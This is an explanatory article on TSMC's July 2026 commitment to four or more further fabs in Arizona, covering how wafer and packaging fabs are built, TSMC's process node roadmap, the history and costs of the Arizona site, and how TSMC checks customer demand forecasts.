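# TSMC's July 2026 plan for four or more additional fabs in Arizona

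## What a 2nm fab is and how one gets built

On 16 July 2026 TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), the world's largest contract chipmaker, said it would invest a further $100 billion in Arizona, bringing its stated total for the state to $265 billion. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C.C. Wei, the company's chairman and chief executive, told analysts to expect "probably additional four or more fabs" but gave no firm schedule. His count includes two kinds of factory.

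A fab is a chip factory. A foundry, or contract chipmaker, uses its fabs to make chips that other companies design. TSMC is a foundry, and its customers include Apple, Nvidia and AMD. High-performance computing, the category in which TSMC counts AI processors, brought in 66% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and smartphones brought in 22%. Customers cannot easily move from one foundry to another, because they fit each design to a particular foundry's process. Wei said in July that it takes about five years to choose a technology, try it on test chips, prepare the capacity and bring production up to volume. So a foundry has to plan its fabs around what its customers expect to sell years later.

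### Wafer fabs and packaging fabs

A wafer fab, which the industry calls the front end, starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 300 millimetres (twelve inches) across, and builds circuits on it layer by layer. Lithography machines project each layer's pattern onto the wafer with light, and other machines deposit material, etch it away or alter its electrical properties. One wafer yields several hundred phone processors or roughly sixty of the largest AI chips, each called a "die" at this stage. TSMC's wafer fabs make logic chips, which do the computing. Other companies make the memory that sits beside them in an AI processor.

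An advanced packaging fab, the back end, joins finished dies into one working unit. AI processors need this step because a lithography machine in the front end can print an area of only about 26 by 33 millimetres in one exposure, which engineers call a reticle. Designers of AI processors want far more silicon than that, with memory close enough to supply it with data. TSMC mainly uses a method called CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate", which sets several compute dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory side by side on a shared base. In April 2026 TSMC (2026) said that it was producing 5.5-reticle CoWoS packages and planned a 14-reticle version for 2028, with room for about ten large compute dies and twenty memory stacks. Fourteen reticles cover about 12,000 square millimetres, the area of a square about eleven centimetres on a side.

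A shortage at either stage therefore delays the finished processor, even if the other stage has spare capacity. Wei said in July that packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth, and he welcomed rival packaging methods that would reduce the demand on TSMC. TSMC also spends much more on wafer fabs than on packaging. Of its 2026 capital budget of $60 billion to $64 billion, it assigned 70% to 80% to advanced process technologies, mostly wafer fabs and their machines, and 10% to 20% to packaging, testing, mask making and other items combined. A count of "fabs" that includes both kinds is therefore a poor guide to a site's wafer output or cost.

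### What "2nm" means

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, consisting of a set of production steps and the design rules for using them. Nodes are named after lengths, which decades ago roughly matched the size of a feature on the chip but no longer do. On its technology page, TSMC lists N2P, an improved version of its first 2nm-class process, as having 1.15 times the chip density of N3E, an improved version of its 3nm process. If the names were real lengths, the move from 3nm to 2nm would fit 2.25 times as many transistors into the same area. The "A" in A14 stands for angstrom, a tenth of a nanometre, so A14 is nominally 1.4nm. TSMC puts its density gain over a 2nm process at close to 20%, whereas shrinking real lengths from 2nm to 1.4nm would roughly double the density.

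The transistor design changed between 3nm and 2nm. A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on one part, the gate, controls whether current flows through another, the channel. TSMC's N3 process uses the FinFET design, in which the channel is an upright fin and the gate covers three of its sides. N2 is the company's first process with nanosheets. Its channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets, and the gate, according to TechSpot, completely encloses them. A gate that surrounds the channel controls it better, so less current leaks when the switch is off and the chip can do the same work with less power.

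TSMC's nodes, in order, are N3, N2, A16, A14, A13 and A12, with the last four split between two lines. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026), one line now gives phones and other consumer devices a new process every year, with modest gains and little redesign, while the other gives data-centre chips a larger step every two years. A16 and A12, which belong to the data-centre line, move the power wiring to the back of the chip, leaving more room on the front for signals. TSMC calls this Super Power Rail.

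| Node | Transistor | Volume production | TSMC's own comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3 | FinFET | Since late 2022 | – |
| N2 | Nanosheet | Since the fourth quarter of 2025 | N2P against N3E: 18% faster at equal power, or 36% less power at equal speed |
| A16 | Nanosheet, power from the back | 2027 | Against N2P: 8–10% faster, or 15–20% less power |
| A14 | Second-generation nanosheet | 2028 | Against N2: 10–15% faster, or 25–30% less power |
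| A13 | Second-generation nanosheet | 2029 | Against A14: about 6% less area |
| A12 | Second-generation nanosheet, power from the back | 2029 | No figures yet |

Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president at TSMC, said in April that the A16 process would be ready in 2026 but that volume production would begin in 2027, since the timing depended on customers. In August, 李's *专为AI高性能计算设计，台积电1.6nm级A16工艺目标Q4量产* cited a report from the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes that TSMC planned volume production for the fourth quarter of 2026. The two accounts may describe the same schedule, with DigiTimes's sources counting from when the process is ready and Zhang from when customers' products ship in quantity. The table uses Zhang's date because it comes from a named executive.

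A14 will run 10% to 15% faster than N2 at equal power, or use 25% to 30% less power at equal speed. A designer can choose either gain or some of each, but not both in full. The density gain of "close to 20%" is an average for what TSMC treats as a typical chip, with 50% logic, 30% on-chip memory and 20% analogue circuits. For logic alone, the gain is 23%. A13 is a small step from A14. It shrinks A14's dimensions by 3%, which gives the 6% saving in area, and customers can carry their designs over almost unchanged.

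When TSMC says that its new Arizona wafer fabs are for "2-nanometer and below", the phrase covers N2 and everything beneath it in the table. That is a wide range. N2 is already in production, while A14 was still in development in July, when an internal test chip had reached close to 90% of the intended device performance and close to 90% yield on a block of test memory. (Yield is the share of dies that work.)

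N2 has only recently begun to contribute visibly to TSMC's revenue. TSMC dates volume production to the fourth quarter of 2025, but 7nm, 5nm and 3nm made up all of the advanced-process wafer revenue it reported for the first quarter of 2026. The 2nm process first appeared in TSMC's reported revenue shares in the second quarter, at 3% of wafer revenue (TSMC, 2026). Its share was 8% in the third quarter, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the October earnings call. The 3nm process, almost four years into production, accounted for 33%. TSMC expects its yearly capacity for the N2 family to more than double in 2027.

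### From announcement to volume production

In April, on TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei told analysts that, as a rule of thumb, a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. He did not say when the construction period starts, or whether it ends when the building is finished or when the machines inside it work. The stages are much the same for any leading-edge wafer fab.

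Building a fab begins with an announcement, which by itself commits the company to very little. TSMC bases its planned capacity on its estimate of customer demand and revises the plan as that estimate changes. It can also change the intended node. In April, the company said it now planned to use 3nm technology in its second Japanese fab, which it had announced well before.

The builder then applies for permits for the structure and, because a wafer fab handles toxic gases and solvents, for its emissions and waste water. A fab also uses a great deal of water and electricity, so the builder has to arrange supply with the local utilities. Site work often starts while some permit applications are still pending.

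The building shell consists of the foundations, frame, walls and roof. It is heavier than an ordinary factory's because the lithography machines inside must place patterns to within a few nanometres, and floor vibration would spoil the patterns.

Inside the shell, builders fit out the clean room, the sealed hall where chips are made. Fans and filters keep the air nearly free of dust because one particle can ruin a die. The floors above and below carry pipes for ultrapure water, gases and chemicals. Clean-room space can itself be a bottleneck. In April, a JPMorgan analyst asked Wei whether TSMC would build more of it in advance so it could add capacity quickly later. Wei answered that the company was speeding up both clean-room construction and machine purchases.

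The next step is to install the tools, as the industry calls production machines. Moving them in, connecting them and adjusting them takes many months. It also depends on outside suppliers, above all the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that these nodes require. TSMC has said that it orders far enough ahead to be safe. Wendell Huang, the chief financial officer, said in July that he foresaw no bottlenecks. In October he conceded that equipment was in tight supply but gave the same reassurance. Companies can also reuse tools for a later node. In Taiwan, TSMC is converting 5nm tools to make 3nm chips, which adds 3nm output without a new building.

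Once the tools are running, the fab makes trial wafers. Engineers measure the yield, trace the defects and adjust the process until the results match those of an established fab. Customers test the chips in their own products. A new node also goes through risk production, in which customers order wafers before the foundry has fully proved the process. TSMC plans risk production of its A14 node for 2027, a year before volume production.

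Volume production begins when the fab starts making chips for sale in quantity. Output is still low at that point, and by Wei's rule, raising it takes one to two years. N2's share of TSMC's wafer revenue, for example, rose slowly from nothing to 8%.

TSMC's second Arizona fab shows roughly how long the later stages take. TSMC said in April 2026 that construction was complete. 张 reports that in October the company was still moving in and installing tools, and that it expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned. The gap between finishing the building and volume production is therefore at least fourteen months, even though the fab will use a 3nm process that TSMC has been running in Taiwan since 2022.

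Wei said in July that developing a technology such as A14, building capacity for it and bringing it up to volume now takes five to seven years in all. TSMC prefers to do the first part in Taiwan. It reserves land there for its newest node, because the early fabs have to work closely with the research teams, and it is raising N2 output at two sites, Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. An overseas fab normally receives a process after TSMC has made it work in Taiwan. That spares the overseas engineers much of the trial and error, but the local building, tools and workforce still have to go through every stage.

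In October 2025 Wei said that TSMC's plans would let it "scale up to an independent Gigafab cluster" in Arizona. Gigafab is TSMC's own term, which it also uses for its sites in Taiwan, such as the one in Tainan where it is adding 3nm fabs. A Nikkei article from that month, available on the industry forum SemiWiki as *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment* (2025), defines a Gigafab as a cluster able to turn out more than 100,000 twelve-inch wafers a month, or 1.2 million a year. The threshold applies to the whole cluster, so several wafer fabs can reach it together. Packaging fabs don't count towards it because they start no wafers of their own.

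## From one fab to six, 2020 to June 2026

### May 2020: one 5nm fab

TSMC's Arizona plan began with one fairly small fab. On 15 May 2020 TSMC (2020) announced that it intended to build a fab with a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month, a fifth of the minimum for a Gigafab. The fab would use the 5nm process, then TSMC's newest. Construction would start in 2021 and production in 2024, and TSMC expected to spend about $12 billion on the project between 2021 and 2029. At the time, TSMC had only one factory in the United States, in Camas, Washington. By 2024 TSMC was making 3nm chips in Taiwan, so the Arizona fab was set to open a generation behind.

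Politics clearly played a part in the decision. According to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC To Build A 5-Nanometer Fab In Arizona*, the announcement came days after reports that the White House was talking to Intel and TSMC about new advanced fabs in the US. TSMC referred to a "mutual understanding and commitment to support" from the federal government and Arizona, and called American policies that would make such a fab globally competitive "crucial to the success of this project". It was counting on this help before Congress had passed any subsidy for chip factories. TSMC also briefly mentioned customers and the chance to recruit engineers abroad.

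### December 2022: a second fab for 3nm

Congress supplied the subsidy in August 2022 with the CHIPS and Science Act, which set aside $52 billion for chip manufacturing in the United States (Fortune, 2023). On 6 December TSMC (2022) announced that it had started building a second Arizona fab, which would begin producing 3nm chips in 2026. The first fab would now use N4, a refinement of the 5nm process. TSMC expected to invest about $40 billion in the two fabs and produce more than 600,000 wafers a year between them, or 50,000 a month.

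The planned cost for each wafer of monthly capacity had risen from $600,000 in the 2020 plan to about $800,000 in the 2022 plan. The comparison is rough, because the two plans' totals may not cover the same kinds of spending. The second fab's newer process needs more production steps and more expensive machines. TSMC was also finding that Phoenix was an expensive place to build.

TSMC made the announcement at a ceremony in Phoenix for the arrival of the first production machines. The chief executives of Apple, AMD and Nvidia attended. In *Remarks at the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Facility in Phoenix, Arizona*, Biden (2022) presented the fabs as a way to repair the American supply chain. He said the United States had made more than 30% of the world's chips three decades earlier and now made about 10%. He also said Apple, which had been buying all its advanced chips from overseas,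 would move more of its supply to the United States.

Tech Newsday's *TSMC to build more plants in Arizona* (2022) repeated the Financial Times's explanation that geopolitical tensions were pressing TSMC to spread its factories across more countries. Nearly all of TSMC's advanced fabs are in Taiwan, which China claims and threatens militarily. At about the same time, TSMC told investors that it was expanding abroad at its customers' request, and that it hoped to gain their trust, grow further and have access to engineers worldwide. The two explanations are hard to separate. Apple, for example, has no second supplier ready for its most advanced chips, so rising tensions give it stronger commercial reasons to want some of them made outside Taiwan.

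### Early doubts about costs and workers

Three weeks before the ceremony, TSMC had told the US Department of Commerce that building in Phoenix was costing it far more than building in Taiwan. According to the Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC gives insight into Arizona factory to compete for federal chips funding*, the company wrote on 14 November that it had no great difficulty raising capital and that "the real barrier is comparative cost to build and operate". It blamed inflation in materials and shipping, federal rules that enlarged the project, the price and productivity of local labour, extra site work, and state and local taxes. The same fab in Taiwan would be "considerably less capital intensive", it wrote, without saying by how much. TSMC had an incentive to stress the expense, because the department would award the CHIPS Act grants and the company was urging officials to make as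 much money available as they could.

On TSMC's earnings call in January 2023, Wendell Huang, the chief financial officer, declined to give an overall cost gap between Taiwan and the United States, but said that constructing the building and facilities could cost four to five times as much in the United States. Some accounts date this estimate to 2022, probably because the call covered the last quarter of that year. *How Much Does Deglobalization Cost* (Xu, 2023) lists the causes Huang gave: labour, permits, health and safety rules, recent inflation, and "people and learning curve costs".

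The multiple is easy to misread as the price of a whole fab. According to Insider Monkey's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (NYSE:TSM) Q4 2022 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023), an analyst on the call spoke of the "build-out" as costing five times more, and Jeff Su, the head of investor relations, stepped in to say that the figure applied to construction and not to capital expenditure. Most of the money in a leading-edge fab goes on production machines, which cost roughly the same wherever they stand. If construction makes up a share *b* of a fab's cost in Taiwan and costs *m* times as much in Arizona, and the machines cost the same in both places, the Arizona fab costs

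1 + *b*(*m* − 1)

times as much as the Taiwanese one. With *m* at 5, a construction share of 10% gives 1.4 times the cost, and a share of 20% gives 1.8 times. Huang would not say what the share was, so these are only illustrations, but they show how a fivefold difference in construction can leave a much smaller one in the whole.

Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, estimated that making chips in the United States cost about 50% more than in Taiwan, according to insideHPC's *TSMC’s $40B US Investment* (2022), which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting. People familiar with the project told the Journal that TSMC was shipping as much equipment as it could from Taiwan, including clean-room equipment, because American suppliers charged more or had none to sell.

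The other worry was staffing. The Arizona company had about 1,000 employees at the end of 2022 and planned to double that within a year. It was offering engineers in Taiwan twice their salary to move, insideHPC reported, while Xu described new American staff going to Taiwan for up to a year and a half of training. In July 2023 a shortage of skilled workers forced TSMC to delay the first fab's start. Mark Liu, then the chairman, said too few workers had the skills to install equipment in a chip factory, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Delays Arizona Fab Deployment to 2025, Citing Shortage of Skilled Workers*. TSMC sent in hundreds of people from Taiwan.

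American unions accused TSMC of inventing the shortage as an excuse to bring in cheaper foreign workers, the South China Morning Post reported. Each side had an interest in its own version. But Liu was talking about fitting out a leading-edge fab, not building work in general, and few Americans had probably done that recently, since the US government itself said the country made none of the most advanced chips. The quarrel was over by April 2024. By then TSMC had signed an agreement with the Arizona Building and Construction Trades Council, and it was aiming for apprentices to do 15% of the work on the site.

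### April 2024: a third fab and a federal award

On 8 April 2024 TSMC (2024) announced a third fab, which would use "2nm or more advanced" processes and start production by the end of the decade. The planned investment rose to more than $65 billion. TSMC also said the second fab would make 2nm chips as well as the 3nm chips it had already promised. Each of the three fabs would have about twice the clean-room area of a standard logic fab, as TSMC's advanced fabs in Taiwan do.

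In a December 2022 release, TSMC announced one new Arizona fab, making two in all. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Preliminary Terms with TSMC* also presents the third fab as an addition to the two TSMC had announced earlier. Some accounts place the third fab in 2022, including Tech Newsday, which wrote the same week as TSMC's release that the company would build "two more" plants in Arizona.

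TSMC announced the third fab on the same day that it and the Commerce Department signed preliminary, non-binding terms for up to $6.6 billion in grants, plus loans. TSMC said it was building the fab to meet strong customer demand. The government cited national security, since American factories' share of the world's chip capacity had fallen from nearly 40% to close to 10%, and TSMC made more than 90% of the world's leading-edge logic chips. With the new fabs, the department expected the United States to make roughly 20% of leading-edge chips by 2030.

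Later that year the department finalized the award. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces CHIPS Incentives Award with TSMC Arizona* adds a commitment to produce A16, the node after N2. TSMC had first planned the site's oldest fab for 5nm, but the site was now meant to reach the company's newest processes. The plan to make 2nm chips in the second fab, however, seems to have lapsed, since throughout 2025 TSMC described that fab only as a 3nm fab and assigned N2 to the third and fourth.

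### The first fab in production

The first fab entered high-volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024. C.C. Wei said on the April 2025 earnings call that the fab's yield was comparable to that of TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, according to MarketBeat's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Q1 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). The U.S. Department of Commerce had already described early yields as on par with those of similar Taiwanese factories.

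Neither gave a percentage, and both had a stake in the fab's success, but the claim is believable. N4 belongs to a family of processes that TSMC had been running since 2020, so the Arizona engineers had an established process to reproduce. The result shows that TSMC can copy a mature process in Phoenix. A 2nm process with a new type of transistor will be harder to copy, although TSMC will by then have run it in Taiwan for years.

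Apple was the first and largest customer. The fab's early products included Apple's A16 processor for iPhones (unrelated to TSMC's A16 process), Apple's S9 chip for watches, and a processor in AMD's Ryzen 9000 series for personal computers. In October 2025, within a year of its opening, the fab began making Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are AI processors for data centres.

In early 2025, output was reportedly about 10,000 wafers a month, half the 20,000 that TSMC planned in 2020, and was expected to climb to 30,000. Apple received tens of millions of Arizona chips that year and said in February 2026 that it would buy more than 100 million in 2026. If one wafer yields 500 working phone processors, 100 million would take 200,000 wafers, or about 17,000 a month. Watch chips are smaller and would need fewer wafers. So Apple's orders alone could plausibly take up most of the monthly output planned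 in 2020.

TSMC (2025) reported more than 3,000 employees in Arizona in March 2025, three times as many as in late 2022. But in April, Wei said that a shortage of construction workers there and the need for permits were holding back the third fab.

Yield is a poor guide to cost, the subject of the sharpest early doubts. The closest measure TSMC publishes is margin dilution, the number of percentage points by which its costlier overseas fabs lower its gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs). On TSMC's *Q2 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), Huang reported dilution of slightly more than one point, mainly from Arizona, in a quarter when the gross margin was 58.6%. TSMC had expected overseas fabs, which include one in Japan, to lower the margin by two to three points in 2025. In October, on TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing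 Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), Huang cut that estimate to one to two points and credited the company's larger overall scale. The forecast for later years remained two to three points at first and three to four afterwards. In April, Huang had attributed the expected later increase to inflation and possible tariff costs.

The one-point drag on TSMC's margin is compatible with Chang's 50%. Suppose that making $100 worth of chips costs $40 in Taiwan and $60 in Arizona, 50% more, and that Arizona supplies 5% of TSMC's revenue. At equal prices, the Arizona chips earn a margin 20 points lower, which reduces the company's overall margin by 5% of 20 points, or one point. The drag grows with Arizona's share of revenue unless costs fall or customers pay more. TSMC hoped that a larger site would cost less to run per wafer, and it had begun talking to its main customers about paying for what Huang called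 "geographic manufacturing flexibility".

### March 2025: three more wafer fabs, and packaging

According to *TSMC will spend $100 billion to expand chip manufacturing in U.S.* (Tang and Price, 2025), President Donald Trump announced at the White House on 3 March 2025, with Wei present, that TSMC would invest another $100 billion in the United States. This raised the planned total to $165 billion. TSMC then issued a release listing three new wafer fabs, two advanced packaging fabs and a research and development centre. Trump spoke of five fabrication facilities, evidently counting the packaging fabs with the wafer fabs. The same confusion arose in July 2026 over headlines about "four or more" fabs.

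The plan now comprised six wafer fabs. TSMC assigned technologies to all of them on its 2025 earnings calls.

| Wafer fab | Announced | Technology in the first plan | Technology by July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | May 2020 | 5nm | N4 |
| Second | December 2022 | 3nm | 3nm |
| Third | April 2024 | 2nm or more advanced | N2 and A16 |
| Fourth | March 2025 | N2 and A16 | N2 and A16 |
| Fifth and sixth | March 2025 | More advanced than N2 and A16 | More advanced than N2 and A16 |

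Packaging was the bigger departure from TSMC's earlier plans. A year earlier the company had promised only to support advanced packaging in the United States through partner companies. Now it would do the work itself, for the first time in the country, and "complete the domestic AI supply chain". Wafers made in Phoenix are of limited use to a maker of AI processors if the dies must cross the Pacific for TSMC to connect them to memory. TSMC did not plan to start its newest packaging methods in Arizona, though. When an analyst asked about panel-level packaging, which TSMC was still studying, Wei said it would most likely begin in Taiwan and move to the United States afterwards.

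Wei said in April that the research centre would have about 1,000 engineers, compared with some 10,000 in all of TSMC's research and development. They will first improve the processes in the Arizona fabs so that the site can run independently. They will also do some exploratory work and cooperate with universities, but Wei did not endorse an analyst's suggestion that they might one day develop whole new nodes.

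TSMC said it was expanding in Arizona to meet demand for AI chips. In April, according to MarketBeat's transcript, Wei said that the spending there was "all because of our customers' request" and named Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm among those customers. He acknowledged talks with the US government and described them as requests for help with permits. There is some reason to doubt this account, because the administration was considering tariffs on imported semiconductors and persistent rumours said that Washington wanted TSMC to take a role in a competitor's factories. Wei denied that TSMC was discussing any joint venture or technology transfer. When an analyst asked whether the $165 billion investment would exempt TSMC from the tariffs, he replied that governments decide tariffs and that a private company was not involved.

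That careful answer does not rule out that TSMC had the tariffs in mind. Unlike the previous plan, the new one did not bring a new federal grant. Wei said he asked only for equal treatment, with subsidies going either to every chipmaker or to none. TSMC may have expanded without a new subsidy because it had enough customers to justify the cost or because it wanted to gain political goodwill, and quite possibly for both reasons. By then it had a working fab in Arizona, and Wei listed "the success of our first fab in Arizona" among the reasons for going further, along with government support and customer partnerships.

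### What the 30% is a share of

On the April 2025 call, and again in July, Wei said that "after completion, around 30% of our 2-nanometer and more advanced capacity" would be in Arizona. That is a share of TSMC's own capacity, whereas the US government's estimate of 20% by 2030 was the share of the world's leading-edge output that all companies together would produce in the United States.

The 30% also leaves out everything older than 2nm. Arizona's first fab makes N4 chips and its second will make 3nm chips, so neither counts towards it. That leaves the third to sixth fabs in Arizona and the 2nm and later fabs in Taiwan, where TSMC said on the same calls that it planned eleven wafer fabs over the next several years. If all eleven were for 2nm and below, and every fab were the same size, Arizona would have four of the fifteen fabs, or 27%. TSMC has confirmed neither assumption, but the result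 is close enough to "around 30%" to suggest that TSMC based its figure on building plans of about this size.

Wei gave no year for "after completion", and in July he said the schedules for the later fabs would depend on customers. Arizona's share will be well below 30% for most of the time until completion, because 2nm production is growing in Taiwan first. Capacity also differs from output, since it is what the fabs could make if they were full.

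Near the end of the April call, an analyst asked whether Arizona would keep the same share of later nodes. Wei replied that 2nm would be the major node of the six fabs, that the 30% figure was based on this, and that the company had not yet discussed the next generation. By that account, the figure is mainly a forecast about 2nm, even though his prepared statement included the words "and more advanced". The share could rise or fall if TSMC filled the fifth and sixth fabs with A14, whose split between Taiwan and Arizona was still undecided.

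Arizona's share also depends on how much TSMC builds elsewhere, and demand for AI chips was leading the company to expand in both places at once. At 30%, Arizona has three wafers of capacity for every seven in the rest of the company. If capacity elsewhere doubled and Arizona's stayed the same, Arizona's share would fall to about 18%. To keep it at 30%, TSMC would have to double its planned Arizona capacity too.

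### Faster upgrades before July 2026

Between its large announcements, TSMC kept revising the plan on its earnings calls. In April 2025 Wei said the company was working to bring forward the second fab because of demand for AI chips. By July it had begun building the third fab and hoped to speed that up too. In October Wei said TSMC was preparing to move Arizona "faster to N2 and more advanced process technologies", again for AI customers, and was close to securing a second large piece of land nearby.

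These revisions are better evidence of commercial demand than the investment totals. An announcement commits TSMC to little, whereas speeding up a fab costs money immediately, and the company would gain little from it unless it expected customers to fill the fab. Continuing pressure from Washington doesn't explain why TSMC would hurry particular processes into particular buildings. The stated total stayed at $165 billion until July 2026.

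## The announcement of 16 July 2026

Two weeks before the announcement, Trump said TSMC was doubling the size of its plants in Arizona, according to Revell's *Trump says Taiwan is doubling the size of chipmaking plant in Arizona* (2026). The expansion TSMC announced on 16 July fell short of a doubling, adding $100 billion to $165 billion, an increase of 61%.

### What Wei said, and what the headlines made of it

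Wei described the plan twice on that day's earnings call. In his prepared statement, he promised "several more semiconductor logic wafer fabs for 2-nanometer and below technologies" and advanced packaging fabs, but did not say how many of either.

Wei gave a number only when Sunny Lin, an analyst at the bank UBS, asked how TSMC planned to bring the new capacity into use. He said the schedule would depend on the market, then raised the number of fabs himself: "How many fabs? Many." He added that there would probably be four or more. Lin remarked that this combined front end and back end, and Wei said "Yes". No other analyst asked about the split between the two.

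In August TSMC posted a marked-up copy of the call transcript that changes "insensible" to "insatiable" in Wei's remarks on A14 but leaves the exchange with Lin as it was. The one-word answer in that exchange is therefore less likely to have been a slip.

Several news reports left out the packaging fabs. The full headline of James's *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (2026), in Tom's Hardware, refers to "at least four more 2nm fabs", although a summary published with the article also mentions packaging facilities. TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026) has almost the same headline. Chan (2026), in *Taiwan’s chip superpower just pledged another $100 billion*, wrote that TSMC would probably build four more fabs, focused on chips at 2nm and below.

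These reports seem to have merged Wei's two descriptions. He applied "2-nanometer and below" only to the wafer fabs, but his "four or more" also included packaging fabs, which don't make transistors. Capacity's *TSMC posts record Q2 profit, commits further $100bn to US expansion* (2026), by contrast, describes four or more fabs for 2nm-and-below logic and advanced packaging. Krish Sankar, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, also counted both kinds in a note quoted in LaPedus's *TSMC Posts Results, Invests $100B More In Arizona*.

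### How many fabs that makes

TSMC had already planned six wafer fabs and two packaging fabs in Arizona. Four or more additional fabs bring the total to at least twelve, not counting the research and development centre. The number of wafer fabs depends on how many of the additional fabs are for packaging.

| New wafer fabs | New packaging fabs | Wafer fabs in all | Packaging fabs in all | Does it fit what Wei said? |
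|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 2 | No, because his four or more included packaging |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 3 | Only if "packaging fabs" can mean one |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | Yes, if "several" can mean two |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 4 | Yes, with five new fabs |

TSMC could still have ten wafer fabs, but only if it builds the new packaging fabs in addition to the four. If it builds exactly four new fabs, an even split between wafer and packaging fabs fits Wei's words best and gives eight wafer fabs. These inferences rely heavily on a few plurals in a spoken statement, so the table is more useful for ruling out the headline version than for choosing among the others.

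On the October earnings call, according to 张, Wei said that TSMC had nearly 20 fabs under construction worldwide, and that over the next several years it would build 13 in Taiwan and another five or six overseas. The regional figures add up to 18 or 19, so they probably refer to the same fabs as the worldwide total. The overseas figure covers only part of the Arizona plan, which by the July count had at least ten facilities to come after the first two wafer fabs. It also mixes wafer fabs with packaging fabs, as the July count did, so it does not settle the matter.

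TSMC may not have decided on a split. In July Evelyn Yu of Goldman Sachs asked how much of the company's capital budget went to packaging alone. Wei answered that TSMC keeps the money flexible and buys machines for whichever end has the bottleneck. It had recently run short even of testers, the machines that check finished chips. Since TSMC shifts its yearly spending this way, it might well leave open what some of its later buildings will be for.

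On 4 December, Wei announced another $100 billion for Arizona while Trump was visiting the site, raising the potential total to $365 billion, according to *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026). The July count does not include anything to be built with this money.

### The shortage behind the plan

Wei's main reason for expanding was that TSMC could not make enough chips. Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank told him that analysts assumed demand for 3nm and newer chips was 30% to 50% above what TSMC could supply, and asked whether it was actually much higher. Wei would not give a figure but called the difference "a very big gap".

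He also declined to update TSMC's growth forecast for AI chips, saying that it kept rising. In January the company had forecast annual growth in the mid-to-high 50s per cent over five years. At 55% a year, sales would multiply about ninefold over that period. TSMC had also shown customers a chart in which capacity for the 2nm family grew by about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, nearly tripling. Wei said in July that the figure was now bigger.

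Almost all of this growth comes from AI. When an analyst asked whether cloud computing, AI on personal devices or higher equipment prices explained the rise in spending, Wei replied, "It's all AI related, everything." He emphasised agentic AI, in which a model carries out tasks by itself. Agentic AI has revived demand for CPUs, the general-purpose processors that work beside AI accelerators in a data centre. Wei said that nearly all designers of such CPUs are TSMC customers, whichever main architecture they use. TSMC therefore loses little if one designer takes business from another.

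TSMC has more to lose if AI spending as a whole falls. Wei said that rising component prices were hurting consumer products, so phones and PCs might not fill the gap. Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research asked whether TSMC's growing reliance on its five largest customers was a risk. Wei said it was not, because many new companies were entering the AI industry. New entrants make TSMC less dependent on any one buyer, but they would probably cut orders at the same time as the established ones.

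Wei expected demand to remain very strong until "probably 2029, 2030", but was not sure whether there would be a dip before then. By his rule of thumb, a fab takes three to five years from the start of building to reach full output, so even one begun in July 2026 would not reach it until between mid-2029 and mid-2031. His forecast therefore ends at about the time the new fabs would begin to earn most of their money.

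Wei also cited "the pressure from the customer" to add capacity, along with inflation in machine prices, when explaining why TSMC had raised its capital budget for the whole company. For Arizona in particular, his prepared statement cited strong multi-year demand from leading US customers.

The shortage alone doesn't explain why TSMC chose Arizona, because it could have reduced the shortage by building the same fabs in Taiwan, where construction costs less. Choosing Arizona makes sense if American customers want chips made in the United States, or if TSMC expects political benefits from making them there. Lin suggested something similar on the call when she said the investment was important for securing TSMC's business in the US.

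### How TSMC tests its customers' forecasts

A foundry pays for a fab years before it sells the chips, so it loses money if customers order less than they predicted. In July Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan asked Wei how TSMC decided how much to build. Wei said he believed that every customer told him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth". He explained that chief executives have to be aggressive, and that they give him aggressive numbers.

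Even if every customer forecasts its demand honestly, the total can be too high. Suppose three chip designers compete to supply the same data centres and each expects to win half the business. Their forecasts would add up to 150% of the market, and if TSMC built enough capacity for all three, a third of it would stand idle.

To correct for this, TSMC estimates demand both from the bottom up, starting with individual customers' product plans, and from the top down, starting with the market as a whole. It also talks to its customers' customers, mainly the cloud companies that buy AI processors for their data centres. These companies can tell TSMC how much computing they plan to install, whichever chip designer wins the order.

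Wei said TSMC then checks the data centres' location, the progress of the buildings and the racks that will hold the chips, to make sure its products do not end up in storage. 张 reports that by October TSMC was sending its own teams to check construction and power supply at data centres in the United States. Wei said the results were good and the cloud companies were well prepared.

These checks should catch a customer who is ordering chips with nowhere to put them. They are less useful for judging a fab that will open around the end of the decade, because a building site in 2026 gives little information about orders in 2030. TSMC also cannot tell from a full data centre whether its owner earns enough to build another. Wei said the company's judgement "might not be correct".

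Some demand may also depend on money from the chip industry itself. Fontanelli pointed out that TSMC's direct customers were investing in or financing the companies that buy their chips, and asked whether TSMC would do the same. Wei said that it had not done so so far. TSMC therefore avoids the risk that these buyers won't repay it, but some of its orders could still be for chips bought with loans from other lenders.

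### Rival foundries

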